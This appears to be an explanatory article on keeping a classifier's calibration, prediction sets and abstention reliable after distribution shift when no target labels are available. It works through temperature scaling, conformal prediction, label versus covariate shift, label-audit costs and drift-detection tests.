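# Keeping a model's uncertainty estimates accurate after deployment, without new labels

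## What does it mean for a model's confidence to be accurate, and how does deployment spoil it?

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as chest X-rays into "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". For each input, most classifiers give every class a probability. These probabilities together are called the posterior, and the largest one serves as the model's confidence in its answer. People use this confidence to make decisions. For example, a hospital might let software clear the scans it rates 99% likely to be normal and send the rest to a radiologist, which makes sense only if about 99 in 100 of the cleared scans are normal.

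Engineers check and adjust such probabilities on labelled examples, which are inputs with recorded right answers. These examples come from one place and period, called the source. The model is then used in another place or at a later time, called the target, where the inputs may look different, some classes may be more common, and nobody supplies the right answers. The research described here aims to keep the probabilities accurate in the target using only labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs.

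### Calibration and its measurement

A model's probabilities are calibrated when they match frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. Formally, if $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $\hat{P}$ the confidence and $Y$ the truth, then

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p)=p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

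Calibration applies to groups of cases, not single cases, and a useless model can still be calibrated. If 10% of patients have a disease, a model that ignores the scan and gives every patient a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated.

No finite dataset holds enough predictions at exactly 0.8 to test the condition directly, so practitioners sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare, within each bin, the average confidence with the share that turned out right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its size:

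$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans. On 600 of them its confidence is above 0.9 and averages 0.95, and it gets 510 (85%) right. On the other 400 its confidence averages 0.70, and it gets 260 (65%) right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, usually written as 8%.

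Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) note in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the bins are drawn and becomes unstable on small test sets. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) relies first on measures such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes. It treats ECE as secondary because the fixed-bin version can be substantially biased. Most papers still report ECE, so most comparisons between them rely on it.

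### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of 2017 were more accurate than their predecessors but worse calibrated, with an ECE typically between 4% and 10%. The most common fault was overconfidence. They proposed a repair with a single adjustable number. Before it produces probabilities, a network computes a raw score $z_k$ for each class $k$, the logit. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before converting logits to probabilities:

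$$p_k=\frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together. With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the first class gets a probability of 0.88 at $T=1$ and 0.73 at $T=2$. The temperature never changes the order of the classes, so the model's answer and accuracy stay the same.

To choose $T$, one searches for the value that makes the recorded labels most probable on a calibration set of labelled source examples held out from training. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, this cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26%. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, still describe temperature scaling as the most popular way to calibrate a classifier. They also warn that if the model happens to make no mistakes on the calibration set, the search drives $T$ towards zero and every confidence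 towards 100%, which does harm when the set was too small to contain a mistake.

The repair depends on Guo and colleagues' stated assumption that the training, calibration and test data all come from the same distribution.

### Prediction sets

A model can return a prediction set instead of a single answer with a confidence. The set is a list of labels, or a range of values, meant to contain the truth with a stated probability. Coverage is the share of sets that do contain it. Conformal prediction builds such sets from the output of any model. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) sets out the split version, which works as follows.

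1. Train the model on one part of the labelled data and keep the rest as a calibration set of $n$ examples.
2. Choose a nonconformity score, a number for how badly a label fits an input according to the model. For a classifier, one minus the probability of the label will do.
3. Compute the score of the true label for every calibration example, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Pick a tolerated error level $\alpha$ and take the score at position $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up. With 99 examples and $\alpha=0.1$, that is the 90th score. Call it $\hat{q}$.
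5. For a new input, put into the set every label whose score is at most $\hat{q}$.

If $\hat{q}$ is 0.85, the set holds every label the model gives a probability of at least 15%. The set may hold one label for a clear image and several for a murky one. For numerical predictions, the score can be the size of the error, and the set is then the prediction plus or minus $\hat{q}$.

The set contains the true label with probability at least $1-\alpha$ if the new example and the 99 calibration examples are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. The new example's score is then equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100, so it falls among the lowest 90 with probability 90%, and whenever it does, the set contains the true label. (Ties between scores can only raise this probability.) The guarantee doesn't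 require a good model, but a poor one produces larger sets. The guarantee is an average over cases, and it no longer holds when the new input comes from a different population than the calibration set, although a weighted version can restore it if only the mix of inputs has changed.

### Abstention

A model can also decline to answer, or pass the case to a person. The simplest rule is to have the model answer only when its confidence reaches a fixed threshold. The answer rate is the share of inputs the model answers, and the error among answered is the share of those answers that are wrong. (Many papers call the answer rate "coverage", which means something else in conformal prediction.) Raising the threshold lowers the answer rate, and it also lowers the error among answered if more confident answers are more likely to be correct.

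In the example of the 1,000 scans, a threshold of 0.9 gives an answer rate of 60%. The model gets 90 of its 600 answers wrong, so the error among answered is 15%. Its average confidence on those scans was 0.95, so a user would have expected an error of 5%. When probabilities are calibrated, the expected error among answered equals one minus the average confidence on the answered cases, so a user can predict the error at any threshold without labels. A user can also choose a threshold without calibrated probabilities, by raising it until the error among answered on the calibration set is low enough, but this too depends on the target resembling the source.

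### How source and target can differ

The joint probability of an input $x$ and a label $y$ factors in two ways, $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$ and $p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$. Researchers usually classify shifts by which factor has changed.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs $p(x)$ changes, while the probability of each label given an input, $p(y\mid x)$, stays the same. Suppose a model built at a city hospital is moved to a hospital in a retirement town. Images typical of older patients become more common, but the probability of disease given any particular image is unchanged. This shift can still disturb calibration, because a model's errors can cancel out over the source data. Suppose the model assigns an 80% probability of disease to two kinds of image, one of which shows the disease 90% of the time and the other 70%. If the two are equally common at the city hospital, the model is calibrated at 80%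 there. If the second kind makes up nine tenths of such images at the new hospital, only 72% of these patients have the disease.

Under label shift, the class frequencies $p(y)$ change, while the inputs that each class produces, $p(x\mid y)$, stay the same. The standard example is an outbreak. Suppose one in ten coughing patients at a clinic has influenza, and fever occurs in 60% of those with influenza and 20% of the rest. Of 100 patients, 6 have both influenza and a fever and 18 have a fever without influenza, so a feverish patient has influenza with probability 6/24, or 25%. Then an outbreak raises the share with influenza to one half. Fever rates in both groups stay the same, but now 30 patients have both influenza and a fever and 10 have only a fever, so the probability rises to 30/40, or 75%. A model that still gives 25% is badly wrong, even though these patients look just like those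 in its training data.

Concept shift is any change in $p(y\mid x)$ that label shift alone does not imply. Suppose a professional body lowers the blood-pressure reading at which doctors diagnose hypertension. Patients have the same readings as last year, but some of those readings now carry a different label. Because the inputs need not change, unlabelled data may contain no trace of the shift.

Real deployments often combine these shifts. In one of the chest X-ray tasks that Roschewitz and colleagues studied, the scanner, the patient population and the frequency of disease all change at once. Even under pure covariate shift, the source data are useful only if every kind of input found in the target also occurs in the source, because old labels give no information about kinds of image that the source never contained. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* states this requirement, known as overlap,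 as a condition for reweighting.

### What happens to calibration in the target

The classic demonstration is *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019). They trained image classifiers, fitted a temperature on held-out clean images, and tested the models on images with 16 kinds of damage, such as blur and noise, each at five intensities. With temperature scaling, the ECE was low when the damage was slight but rose as the damage grew. Across the damaged versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, scaling lowered the median ECE from 12.7% to 4.9%, but a quarter of the versions still had an ECE of 18% or more. On a task of predicting clicks on advertisements, where they scrambled some of the input categories at random, scaling raised the median ECE from 9.7% to 11.3%. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks gave better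 calibration on the damaged images, though it also worsened as the damage grew.

The old temperature probably fails because it was set to correct the network's overconfidence on source data. On damaged images, the network makes many more mistakes, but its logits don't shrink enough to reflect them, so the old temperature is too small.

Three papers from 2026 report the same decay. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, repeated the damaged-image test with a standard 50-layer network. They also trained on three styles of picture, such as clip art and product photographs, and tested on a fourth. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports results for a model trained on digits from house numbers and postal handwriting and tested on a different collection of handwritten digits. Lehmann, Gawlikowski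 and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 pretrained image encoders on satellite and aerial pictures with simulated cloud and other disturbances.

| Source and target | Adjustment on source data | ECE in source | ECE in target | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs; damaged photographs | Temperature scaling | 1.14% | 15.20% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Three picture styles; a fourth style | Temperature scaling | 3.12% | 15.11% | Zhang and colleagues |
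| House numbers and postal digits; other handwritten digits | A calibration loss | 1.54% | 16.2% | *Expectation Consistency Loss* |
| Clear aerial images; the same under cloud (encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images) | None | 2.3% | 44% | Lehmann and colleagues |

The network in the first row classified about 75% of the damaged photographs correctly. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, an ECE of 15% means that its average confidence was about 90%.

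A temperature fitted on other data can still help. Zhang and colleagues found that temperature scaling on held-out validation images halved an ordinary network's ECE on tissue slides from new hospitals, from 12.23% to 6.18%, and cut it from 14.99% to 3.61% on wildlife photographs from new camera sites. Large-scale pretraining also helps. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts and found that classifiers built on pretrained foundation models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch. But the benefit is uneven. In the cloud experiment, encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images became more overconfident than encoders pretrained on everyday photographs, whose ECE rose to 25%. The remaining error varies widely between targets and can't be determined from source data alone.

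Most of the dramatic figures come from tests on artificially damaged images. Ovadia and colleagues class such damage as covariate shift, since a blurred photo of a dog should still be labeled as a dog. But the source data may contain nothing like a heavily blurred or clouded image, in which case overlap fails and there are no similar old examples to reweight. These tests are probably harsher than moving a model between two similar hospitals.

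As calibration worsens, models also get worse at abstaining. Lehmann and colleagues found that, at the heaviest cloud setting, a confidence threshold let the models answer almost every image even though their average accuracy had fallen to 15%.

### Why nobody simply recalibrates

With enough labelled examples from the target, one could measure the new calibration error and fit a new temperature in seconds, but those labels are often unavailable. Some arrive late, because a biopsy may settle a diagnosis weeks after the scan, and a lender learns only after years whether a borrower repays. Others are too expensive, because a specialist has to produce each one. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) observes that many clinics in sub-Saharan Africa cannot practically obtain several independent readings of each case, which may be necessary where experts disagree. In all nine of the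 paper's comparisons, a temperature fitted to single labels matched the spread of human opinion less well than one fitted directly to that spread.

Some cases never get a label. A patient whom the software wrongly clears may not return for the test that would have revealed the mistake, and a bank can't observe whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid a loan. Because the model's output affects which cases get labels, the missing labels are not random.

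*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) concludes that nobody can choose an appropriate fixed temperature for temperature scaling without labelled target data, and that a temperature tuned on the source often fails to transfer. A method that does without those labels has to rely instead on an assumption about how the source and the target differ.

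## What can unlabelled data reveal, and what would it take to learn the rest?

Unlabelled inputs from the target show how often each kind of input now occurs, but not which label goes with which input. A small screening example shows how much depends on what one assumes about the labels.

### One test, two explanations

Suppose a clinic develops a screening test on patients, half of whom are ill. The test is positive for 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy. Among 1,000 patients, 400 ill and 100 healthy people test positive, so the probability of illness is 0.8 after a positive test and, similarly, 0.2 after a negative one. The clinic then offers the test more widely, without making definitive diagnoses, and only 26% of people test positive.

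Label shift is one explanation. If only the frequency of illness has changed, the test is still positive for 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy. The share who are ill, $\pi$, must then satisfy

$$0.8\,\pi+0.2\,(1-\pi)=0.26,$$

which gives $\pi=0.10$. Of 1,000 people, 80 are ill and positive and 180 are healthy and positive, so a positive patient is ill with probability 80/260, or 0.31. (The EM algorithm, the subject of a later section, arrives at the same answer.)

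Covariate shift is another. If only the mix of test results has changed, a patient who tests positive is still ill with probability 0.8, and one who tests negative with probability 0.2. The share of patients who are ill is then 0.26 × 0.8 + 0.74 × 0.2, or 35.6%.

| | Source | Target under label shift | Target under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share testing positive | 50% | 26% | 26% |
| Share who are ill | 50% | 10% | 35.6% |
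| Ill among positives | 80% | 31% | 80% |
| Ill among negatives | 20% | 3% | 20% |
| Positives among the ill | 80% | 80% | 58% |
| Positives among the healthy | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| Accuracy of "positive means ill" | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy of "everyone is healthy" | 50% | 90% | 64% |

Both explanations fit the unlabelled data perfectly. Testing a million more people would make the 26% figure more precise but would not show which explanation is correct. Without any assumptions, the data are compatible with any share of ill people, from none to everyone.

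The rule "positive means ill" is right 80% of the time in both cases. Under label shift, this is because the test is equally good at recognizing the ill and the healthy. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* shows algebraically that such a test has the same accuracy at any prevalence. Because the model also has 80% confidence in every answer, its expected calibration error is zero. Yet under label shift only 31% of its positive answers are right, compared with 97% of its negative ones. A measure based only on confidence in the chosen answer misses this serious fault.

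### Why the two assumptions diverge

The share of positive results fell by 24 percentage points. Under label shift, the share of people who are ill fell by 40 points, which is 24 divided by 0.6, the difference between the test's positive rates among the ill and the healthy. Under covariate shift, it fell by 14.4 points, which is 24 multiplied by 0.6, the difference between the probabilities of illness after a positive and a negative result. With a perfect test, both differences would be 1 and the two estimates would be equal, but they move further apart as the test gets weaker.

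In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick (2024) demonstrated this by simulating a classifier that scores each item between 0 and 1. They created source and target datasets of 20,000 items each and estimated the share of positive items in the target in two ways. For one estimate, they assumed that each class keeps its distribution of scores, as it does under label shift. For the other, they assumed that items with a given score keep the same probability of being positive. This second assumption is a little stronger than covariate shift, because inputs with different probabilities of being positive can receive the same score, and their mix can change.

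| What stayed the same in the simulated data | Classifier | True share in target | Estimate assuming stable scores within each class | Estimate assuming stable probabilities at each score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores within each class | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Scores within each class | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Probability at each score | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Probability at each score | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

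Even the weak classifier gave a good estimate when the assumption was right. When it was wrong, the strong classifier was off by 3 to 7 percentage points and the weak classifier by 36 to 65. In the last row, the true share was still close to its source value of 31%, but the label-shift method estimated it at 98%.

Sampling error is often small by comparison. Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, study an estimator that generalizes the calculation for the screening test:

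$$\hat\pi=\frac{\bar g_{\text{target}}-\bar g_{\text{healthy}}}{\bar g_{\text{ill}}-\bar g_{\text{healthy}}}$$

Here $g$ is any number computed from the input, such as the test result or a classifier's score, and the bars denote averages over the unlabelled target and the two labelled source classes. With the test result as $g$, the formula gives (0.26 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20), or 0.10. The denominator can't be zero, so a test that is positive equally often in both classes can't be used to estimate how common they are. With 1,000 labelled source patients and an unlimited number of unlabelled ones, their formula for the estimator's variance gives a 95% margin of about 5 points around the 10%. That margin is much smaller than the gap between the estimates under the two assumptions, which is more than 25 points.

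### Grounds for choosing

Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out label shift. Under label shift, the target is a blend of the source's ill and healthy patients, so between 20% and 80% of people must test positive. If only 10% did, the estimated prevalence would be minus 17%, and something other than the class frequencies must have changed. Vaz and colleagues developed a statistical test of a weaker version of the assumption, which concerns only the chosen summary $g$. Passing such a test does not confirm label shift, because data can fit label shift even when another kind of shift produced them. The 26% in the example fits label shift perfectly and would do so even if the actual change were covariate shift. Covariate shift is even harder to reject, because any mix of inputs is compatible with it as long as overlap holds.

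Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, concludes that without target labels one cannot know in advance whether label shift or covariate shift has occurred, and that the choice between them must be justified by something other than the data. The justification is usually causal. Label shift is the natural model when the class produces the features, as a disease produces symptoms, and covariate shift is the natural model when the features produce the label. Wu and Resnick give online comments as an example of covariate shift, since a writer's words cause readers to see a comment as toxic.

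Even for medical tests, causal reasoning doesn't settle which kind of shift has occurred. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that a test's error rates depend on how many people are close to the diagnostic borderline. A population with less disease often has milder cases too, and these are easier to miss. A test moved to such a population therefore typically detects a smaller share of the ill and clears a larger share of the healthy. The covariate-shift column of the table above shows the same pattern, with 58% of the ill testing positive instead of 80%.

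In their hypothetical example, a doctor wants to use a test for bacterial infection where 10% of patients are infected. One study compared hospital patients who had clear infections with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and found the test 97% accurate in both groups. At that accuracy, a patient who tests positive has a 78% chance of being infected. A second study, in the general population, found that the test detected 72% of infections and cleared 92% of the uninfected, which lowers the chance to 50%. A doctor who corrects the hospital figures only for prevalence assumes label shift and will be overconfident. Such changes in error rates are common in practice but not universal. A review cited by Usher-Smith and colleagues found a significant association between prevalence and error rates in one in three of the 23 meta-analyses it examined.

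Wu and Resnick also compared the two assumptions on real data. They paid crowdworkers to label about 3,500 comments from August 2021 as toxic or not, and used these labels to interpret the scores of Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier. They then used each assumption to estimate the share of toxic comments on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube for every week of 2022. The gap between the two estimates was much larger than the sampling error. Towards the end of the year, Twitter/X had a lower estimated share of toxic comments than Reddit under one assumption and a higher share under the other.

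A software update in May 2022 gave Wu and Resnick some evidence about which assumption to prefer. The updated classifier gave many comments lower scores, and the label-shift estimates dropped sharply, while those based on stable probabilities moved only slightly. Commenters probably did not become more polite that week, so Wu and Resnick favour the assumption of stable probabilities for this task. More generally, they suggest running two independent classifiers and preferring the assumption under which their estimates agree. Agreement is circumstantial evidence, because two classifiers can share a flaw, but the check requires no target labels.

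### When can accuracy be known without labels?

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved when accuracy on the target can be determined without target labels. Suppose an analyst knows exactly the source distribution, including its labels, and how often each input occurs in the target. The analyst can determine the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if this knowledge and the assumptions about the shift leave a single possibility for the target's label probabilities $p_t(y\mid x)$.

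The label probabilities and the mix of inputs together determine every classifier's accuracy. But if two different sets of label probabilities remain possible, the analyst can't determine the accuracy of every classifier. Consider one that, wherever the two sets disagree, chooses the class that is less likely under the first set than under the second. It makes more errors if the first set is true, and the analyst can't tell which set is true. In the screening example, illness is more likely under covariate shift than under label shift for both positive and negative patients, so this classifier labels everyone healthy. Its error is 35.6% under covariate shift and 10% under label shift.

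The theorem concerns methods that must work for every classifier, though a particular classifier may have the same accuracy in all the remaining possibilities, as "positive means ill" does. Every method of estimating accuracy, including the one Garg and colleagues propose, therefore depends on some assumption about the shift, stated or not.

The same unlabelled data can fit both label shift and covariate shift, as an example with two bell curves, or Gaussians, shows. Each case has a single measurement. In the source, the measurements of class 0 and class 1 follow bell curves centred on different values, and a share $\alpha$ of cases belongs to class 0. In the target, the measurements follow a blend of the same two curves, but with a share $\beta$ in place of $\alpha$. Label shift explains this naturally, as a change in the share of class 0 from $\alpha$ to $\beta$. Covariate shift also explains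 it, if some measurements have become more common and each has kept its old label probabilities.

Under either assumption, one can calculate a classifier's target error by giving each source example an importance weight, which says how much more common its input or class is in the target than in the source. The two sets of weights are

$$w(x)=\frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)} \quad\text{(covariate shift)}, \qquad w(y)=\frac{p_t(y)}{p_s(y)} \quad\text{(label shift)}.$$

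For the screening test, the covariate-shift weights are 0.52 for patients who test positive and 1.48 for those who test negative. The label-shift weights are 0.2 for ill patients and 1.8 for healthy ones. The rule "everyone is healthy" is wrong for every ill patient. In the source data, 40% of all patients are ill and test positive, and 10% are ill and test negative. The covariate-shift weights therefore give the rule an error rate of 0.40 × 0.52 + 0.10 × 1.48, or 35.6%, while the label-shift weights give 0.50 × 0.2, or 10%.

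Garg and colleagues' claim that the two errors in their example differ for every classifier is slightly too strong, because one term in the derivation has the wrong sign. With the sign corrected, the two terms have opposite signs and can cancel, as they do when the source classes are equally common and the classifier's threshold is midway between the curves. The conclusion still stands, since the errors differ for other classifiers and no single method can be right under both assumptions for all of them.

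### Assumptions that are strong enough

The same theorem also implies that if an assumption determines the label probabilities, accuracy and calibrated probabilities can be recovered without any target labels. Covariate shift with overlap is one such assumption. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) extends the result to source data in which only some cases are labelled and those cases weren't chosen at random. It uses the source data to estimate the model's expected loss for each kind of input, then averages these estimates over the target's inputs.

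Label shift also suffices, provided that the classes produce sufficiently different inputs, and it doesn't have to be uniform. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) lets the class frequencies change by a different amount in each group of people, such as men and women. If a share $\pi_a$ of group $a$ belongs to the positive class in the target, the group's error is

$$\pi_a\,(1-\mathrm{TPR}_a)+(1-\pi_a)\,\mathrm{FPR}_a,$$

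where the true-positive rate $\mathrm{TPR}_a$ and false-positive rate $\mathrm{FPR}_a$ come from labelled source data and $\pi_a$ comes from unlabelled target data.

Attempts to avoid the choice by allowing both kinds of shift have had mixed results. One proposal assumes that each example's importance weight is the product of a factor for its input and a factor for its label, which covers covariate shift and label shift as special cases. The proposal includes a method for estimating these factors from unlabelled data, but Tasche proves that such data do not fully determine them. The screening example shows why, since both of its explanations have this form and fit the same data.

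*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) gets further with a narrower assumption. The label and a few features can change together, but the distribution of the remaining features given the label and those few stays the same. If these conditional distributions are different enough from one another, the target inputs determine the whole shift. The paper also shows that the restriction to a few features is necessary. This result doesn't help with the screening test, which has only one feature.

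### The cost of covering every class without labels

Prediction sets seem to avoid this problem, because a cautious method can add classes to a set until it is safe. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, worked out how small the sets can be while still providing coverage within every class. This means that at least 90% of the cases that truly belong to a class must have that class in their set. Overall coverage of 90% is a weaker requirement, because a method can meet it while missing nearly every case of a rare disease. A method could meet the stronger requirement by listing every class for every input, but this would not narrow down the answer.

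The proof compares two possible targets with identical inputs. Suppose a model classifies chest X-rays and one class is tuberculosis. In both targets, 20% of images show a faint pattern that the model scores as a poor match for tuberculosis, and another 5% are typical tuberculosis cases. In the first target, the faint pattern is always harmless, so a prediction set needs to include tuberculosis only for images that look typical. In the second, the faint pattern is always tuberculosis, so four fifths of all tuberculosis cases show it.

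A method without target labels sees the same images in both worlds and behaves identically in both. To include 90% of the cases in the second world, it has to list tuberculosis for at least 87.5% of the faint images even if it catches every typical case. In the first world all of these additions are useless, and they enlarge the average set by 0.175 labels. In general, if the ambiguous region holds a share $m$ of all inputs and would hold a share $\theta$ of the class in the second world, the needless enlargement is at least

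$$\frac{m\,(\theta-\alpha)}{\theta},$$

where $\alpha$ is the tolerated error. Randomizing the sets doesn't help, and neither do more unlabelled images.

The result is a worst case over unrestricted shifts, so label-free methods may still work in some deployments. Han and colleagues stress that it does not affect guarantees under covariate shift or label shift. Either assumption would rule out one of the two worlds. Old labels can be used to learn whether the faint pattern means tuberculosis under covariate shift with overlap, or what share of tuberculosis patients have the pattern under label shift.

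In a simulation by Han and colleagues, coverage stayed close to its target when the method assumed the right kind of shift and fell when it assumed the wrong kind. They generated pure label shift with 10 and 60 classes and set a separate threshold for each class on source data. Coverage of the worst class was 89%, against an intended 90%. When they instead corrected for covariate shift, by weighting examples according to how common their inputs had become, coverage of the worst class fell to between 80% and 87%.

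### The price in labels

Target labels can supply the missing information, and the number needed depends on how much one already assumes. If the clinic is certain that one of the two explanations is correct, it could definitively diagnose 20 randomly chosen positive patients. About 6 should be ill under label shift and 16 under covariate shift. If the clinic accepts covariate shift when 12 or more are ill, and label shift otherwise, it will be wrong at most about 1% of the time. But the answer is reliable only if one of the two explanations is in fact correct.

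*Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) addresses a similar case, where practitioners already have a candidate correction, for example from a regulatory specification, and use scarce labels to confirm it as those labels arrive. The paper still recommends unlabelled data for estimating the size of a label shift from scratch.

Without any candidate explanations, more work is needed. Han and colleagues propose a labelled audit, which sets a new threshold for each of the $K$ classes as follows.

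1. Collect $m$ labelled target examples of the class and compute the nonconformity score of the true label for each.
2. Sort the scores. The ideal threshold is the score that exactly 90% of all target cases of this class would stay below or match, and its value is unknown.
3. Choose the lowest position in the sorted list whose score has at most a small chance, $\delta/(2K)$, of falling short of the ideal threshold. The binomial distribution gives this position.
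4. If even the highest score is not safe enough, set the threshold to infinity, so that every prediction set contains the class.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every class then has at least the intended coverage, whatever the shift. An infinite threshold keeps this promise but makes the class useless as information. The highest of $m$ scores falls short only if all of them do, which happens with probability $(1-\alpha)^m$ for continuous scores. A finite threshold therefore requires

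$$m \ge \frac{\log\{\delta/(2K)\}}{\log(1-\alpha)},$$

rounded up. For 90% coverage with 95% confidence, this is 57 labels per class with 10 classes, 74 with 60 classes and 91 with 345. The totals are 570, 4,440 and 31,395. Ordinary conformal prediction needs only 9 labels per class for a finite threshold, but its guarantee is an average over all the audits one might have collected. The larger number buys confidence in the particular audit at hand, for every class at once.

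A finite threshold can still be far too high. To bring every threshold within $\varepsilon$ of its ideal value, the audit needs a number of labels per class proportional to $\log K/\varepsilon^2$, if the scores are not too sparse near that value. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore takes four times as many labels. Han and colleagues prove that no method that fixes its number of labels per class in advance can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. By their simplest formula, with 10 classes, about 4,800 labels per class are enough to keep every class's coverage between 90% and 95%. An exact calculation would give a smaller number.

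These counts also assume that someone can find examples of each class to label. If labellers work through target cases in random order, the rarest class determines how many labels are needed. In simulations with 345 classes, Han and colleagues drew 31,395 labels, enough for 91 per class if spread evenly. When the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, an average of 59% of the thresholds remained infinite. To make all of them finite nine times out of ten, the sample had to be large enough to include about 137 examples of the rarest class on average. If that class makes up one case in a thousand, this requires about 137,000 labels.

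### Audits and old thresholds on real data

Han and colleagues also measured how badly source thresholds fail on real shifts. In the action-recognition tasks, a model identifies what a person is doing from the movements of their skeleton. The other tasks use photographs and drawings. The intended coverage was 90% in every task. In each cell below, the first figure is for one threshold shared by all classes and the second is for a separate threshold per class, both set on source data alone.

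| Shift (number of classes) | Overall coverage | Average of weakest tenth of classes | Worst class | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, new people (60) | 88%; 88% | 74%; 81% | 70%; 77% | 3.9; 4.7 |
| Actions, new camera views (60) | 92%; 93% | 83%; 90% | 80%; 88% | 4.2; 5.2 |
| Actions, different sensor and dataset (5) | 50%; 49% | 0%; 0% | 0%; 0% | 0.7; 0.8 |
| Small photographs, added noise (100) | 84%; 82% | 56%; 71% | 39%; 67% | 2.6; 3.6 |
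| Clip art to photographs (65) | 98%; 97% | 82%; 89% | 19%; 86% | 1.6; 3.3 |
| Sketches to photographs (345) | 97%; 95% | 87%; 78% | 46%; 62% | 4.9; 13.9 |

Prediction sets can have good overall coverage and still miss one class most of the time. When the data changed from clip art to photographs, 98% of sets contained the true label, but for one class only 19% did. Using a separate threshold for each class fixed most of that failure, but it did not help when the sensor changed. On sketches, it improved coverage for the worst class but lowered average coverage across the worst-covered tenth of classes and nearly tripled the size of the sets. The source thresholds did not indicate beforehand which outcome to expect.

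A small set of new labels can do worse than a large stock of old ones. For actions performed by new people, Han and colleagues replaced about 334 source calibration examples per class with 19 labelled target examples per class and applied ordinary conformal prediction. Coverage in the weakest tenth of classes was 76%, compared with 79% using the source thresholds, and the prediction sets were larger, at 7.0 labels instead of 4.6. The target examples did better than the source once there were around 42 per class, or about 2,500 in total.

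The stricter audit, which gives a guarantee for all 60 classes at once, first gave finite thresholds at 74 labels per class. At 79 labels per class, its prediction sets were 4.4 times as large as those of ordinary conformal prediction with the same labels, and at 149 they were still 2.25 times as large.

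## Can a deployed model detect a change, and tell whether it does harm?

Few organisations can afford thousands of new labels for every site and season. A cheaper plan is to monitor the unlabelled inputs for changes and buy labels only when something looks wrong. Software can detect changes by comparing recent inputs with a stored sample of the source data. Detecting a change is much easier than telling whether it harms the model.

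### Comparing new inputs with old ones

A two-sample test compares two collections of data and gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both came from the same population. The monitor raises an alarm if the p-value falls below a chosen level, usually 0.05. Tests on thousands of pixels at once are poor at detecting changes, so engineers usually reduce each input to a few numbers first, such as the probabilities the model gives to each class or the features it computes internally.

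The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test works on one number per input, for example the probability of pneumonia. For every possible threshold $z$, it compares the share of old scores at or below $z$ with the share of new ones. The test statistic is the largest gap:

$$Z=\sup_z\,\bigl|F_{\text{old}}(z)-F_{\text{new}}(z)\bigr|$$

Suppose the gap is widest at 0.2, where 30% of old scans and 45% of new scans score at or below it. With 200 scans in each sample, chance produces a gap of more than about 14 points only 5% of the time, so this 15-point gap triggers an alarm. With 100 scans in each, the limit is 19 points and the monitor misses the same gap. A model with ten classes produces ten numbers per input, and testing each one separately gives ten chances of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by ten, which raises the limit for 200 scans to 17 points.

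Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) handles several features at once. It needs a measure of similarity between two inputs, usually one that equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as their features move apart. If $\kappa$ is this measure and the bars denote averages over pairs of inputs, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\bar\kappa_{\text{old, old}}+\bar\kappa_{\text{new, new}}-2\,\bar\kappa_{\text{old, new}}.$$

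If nothing has changed, old inputs resemble new ones as much as they resemble each other, and the terms roughly cancel. To find out how large the value can get by chance, one pools all the inputs, splits them at random into two groups, recomputes the value, and repeats this many times.

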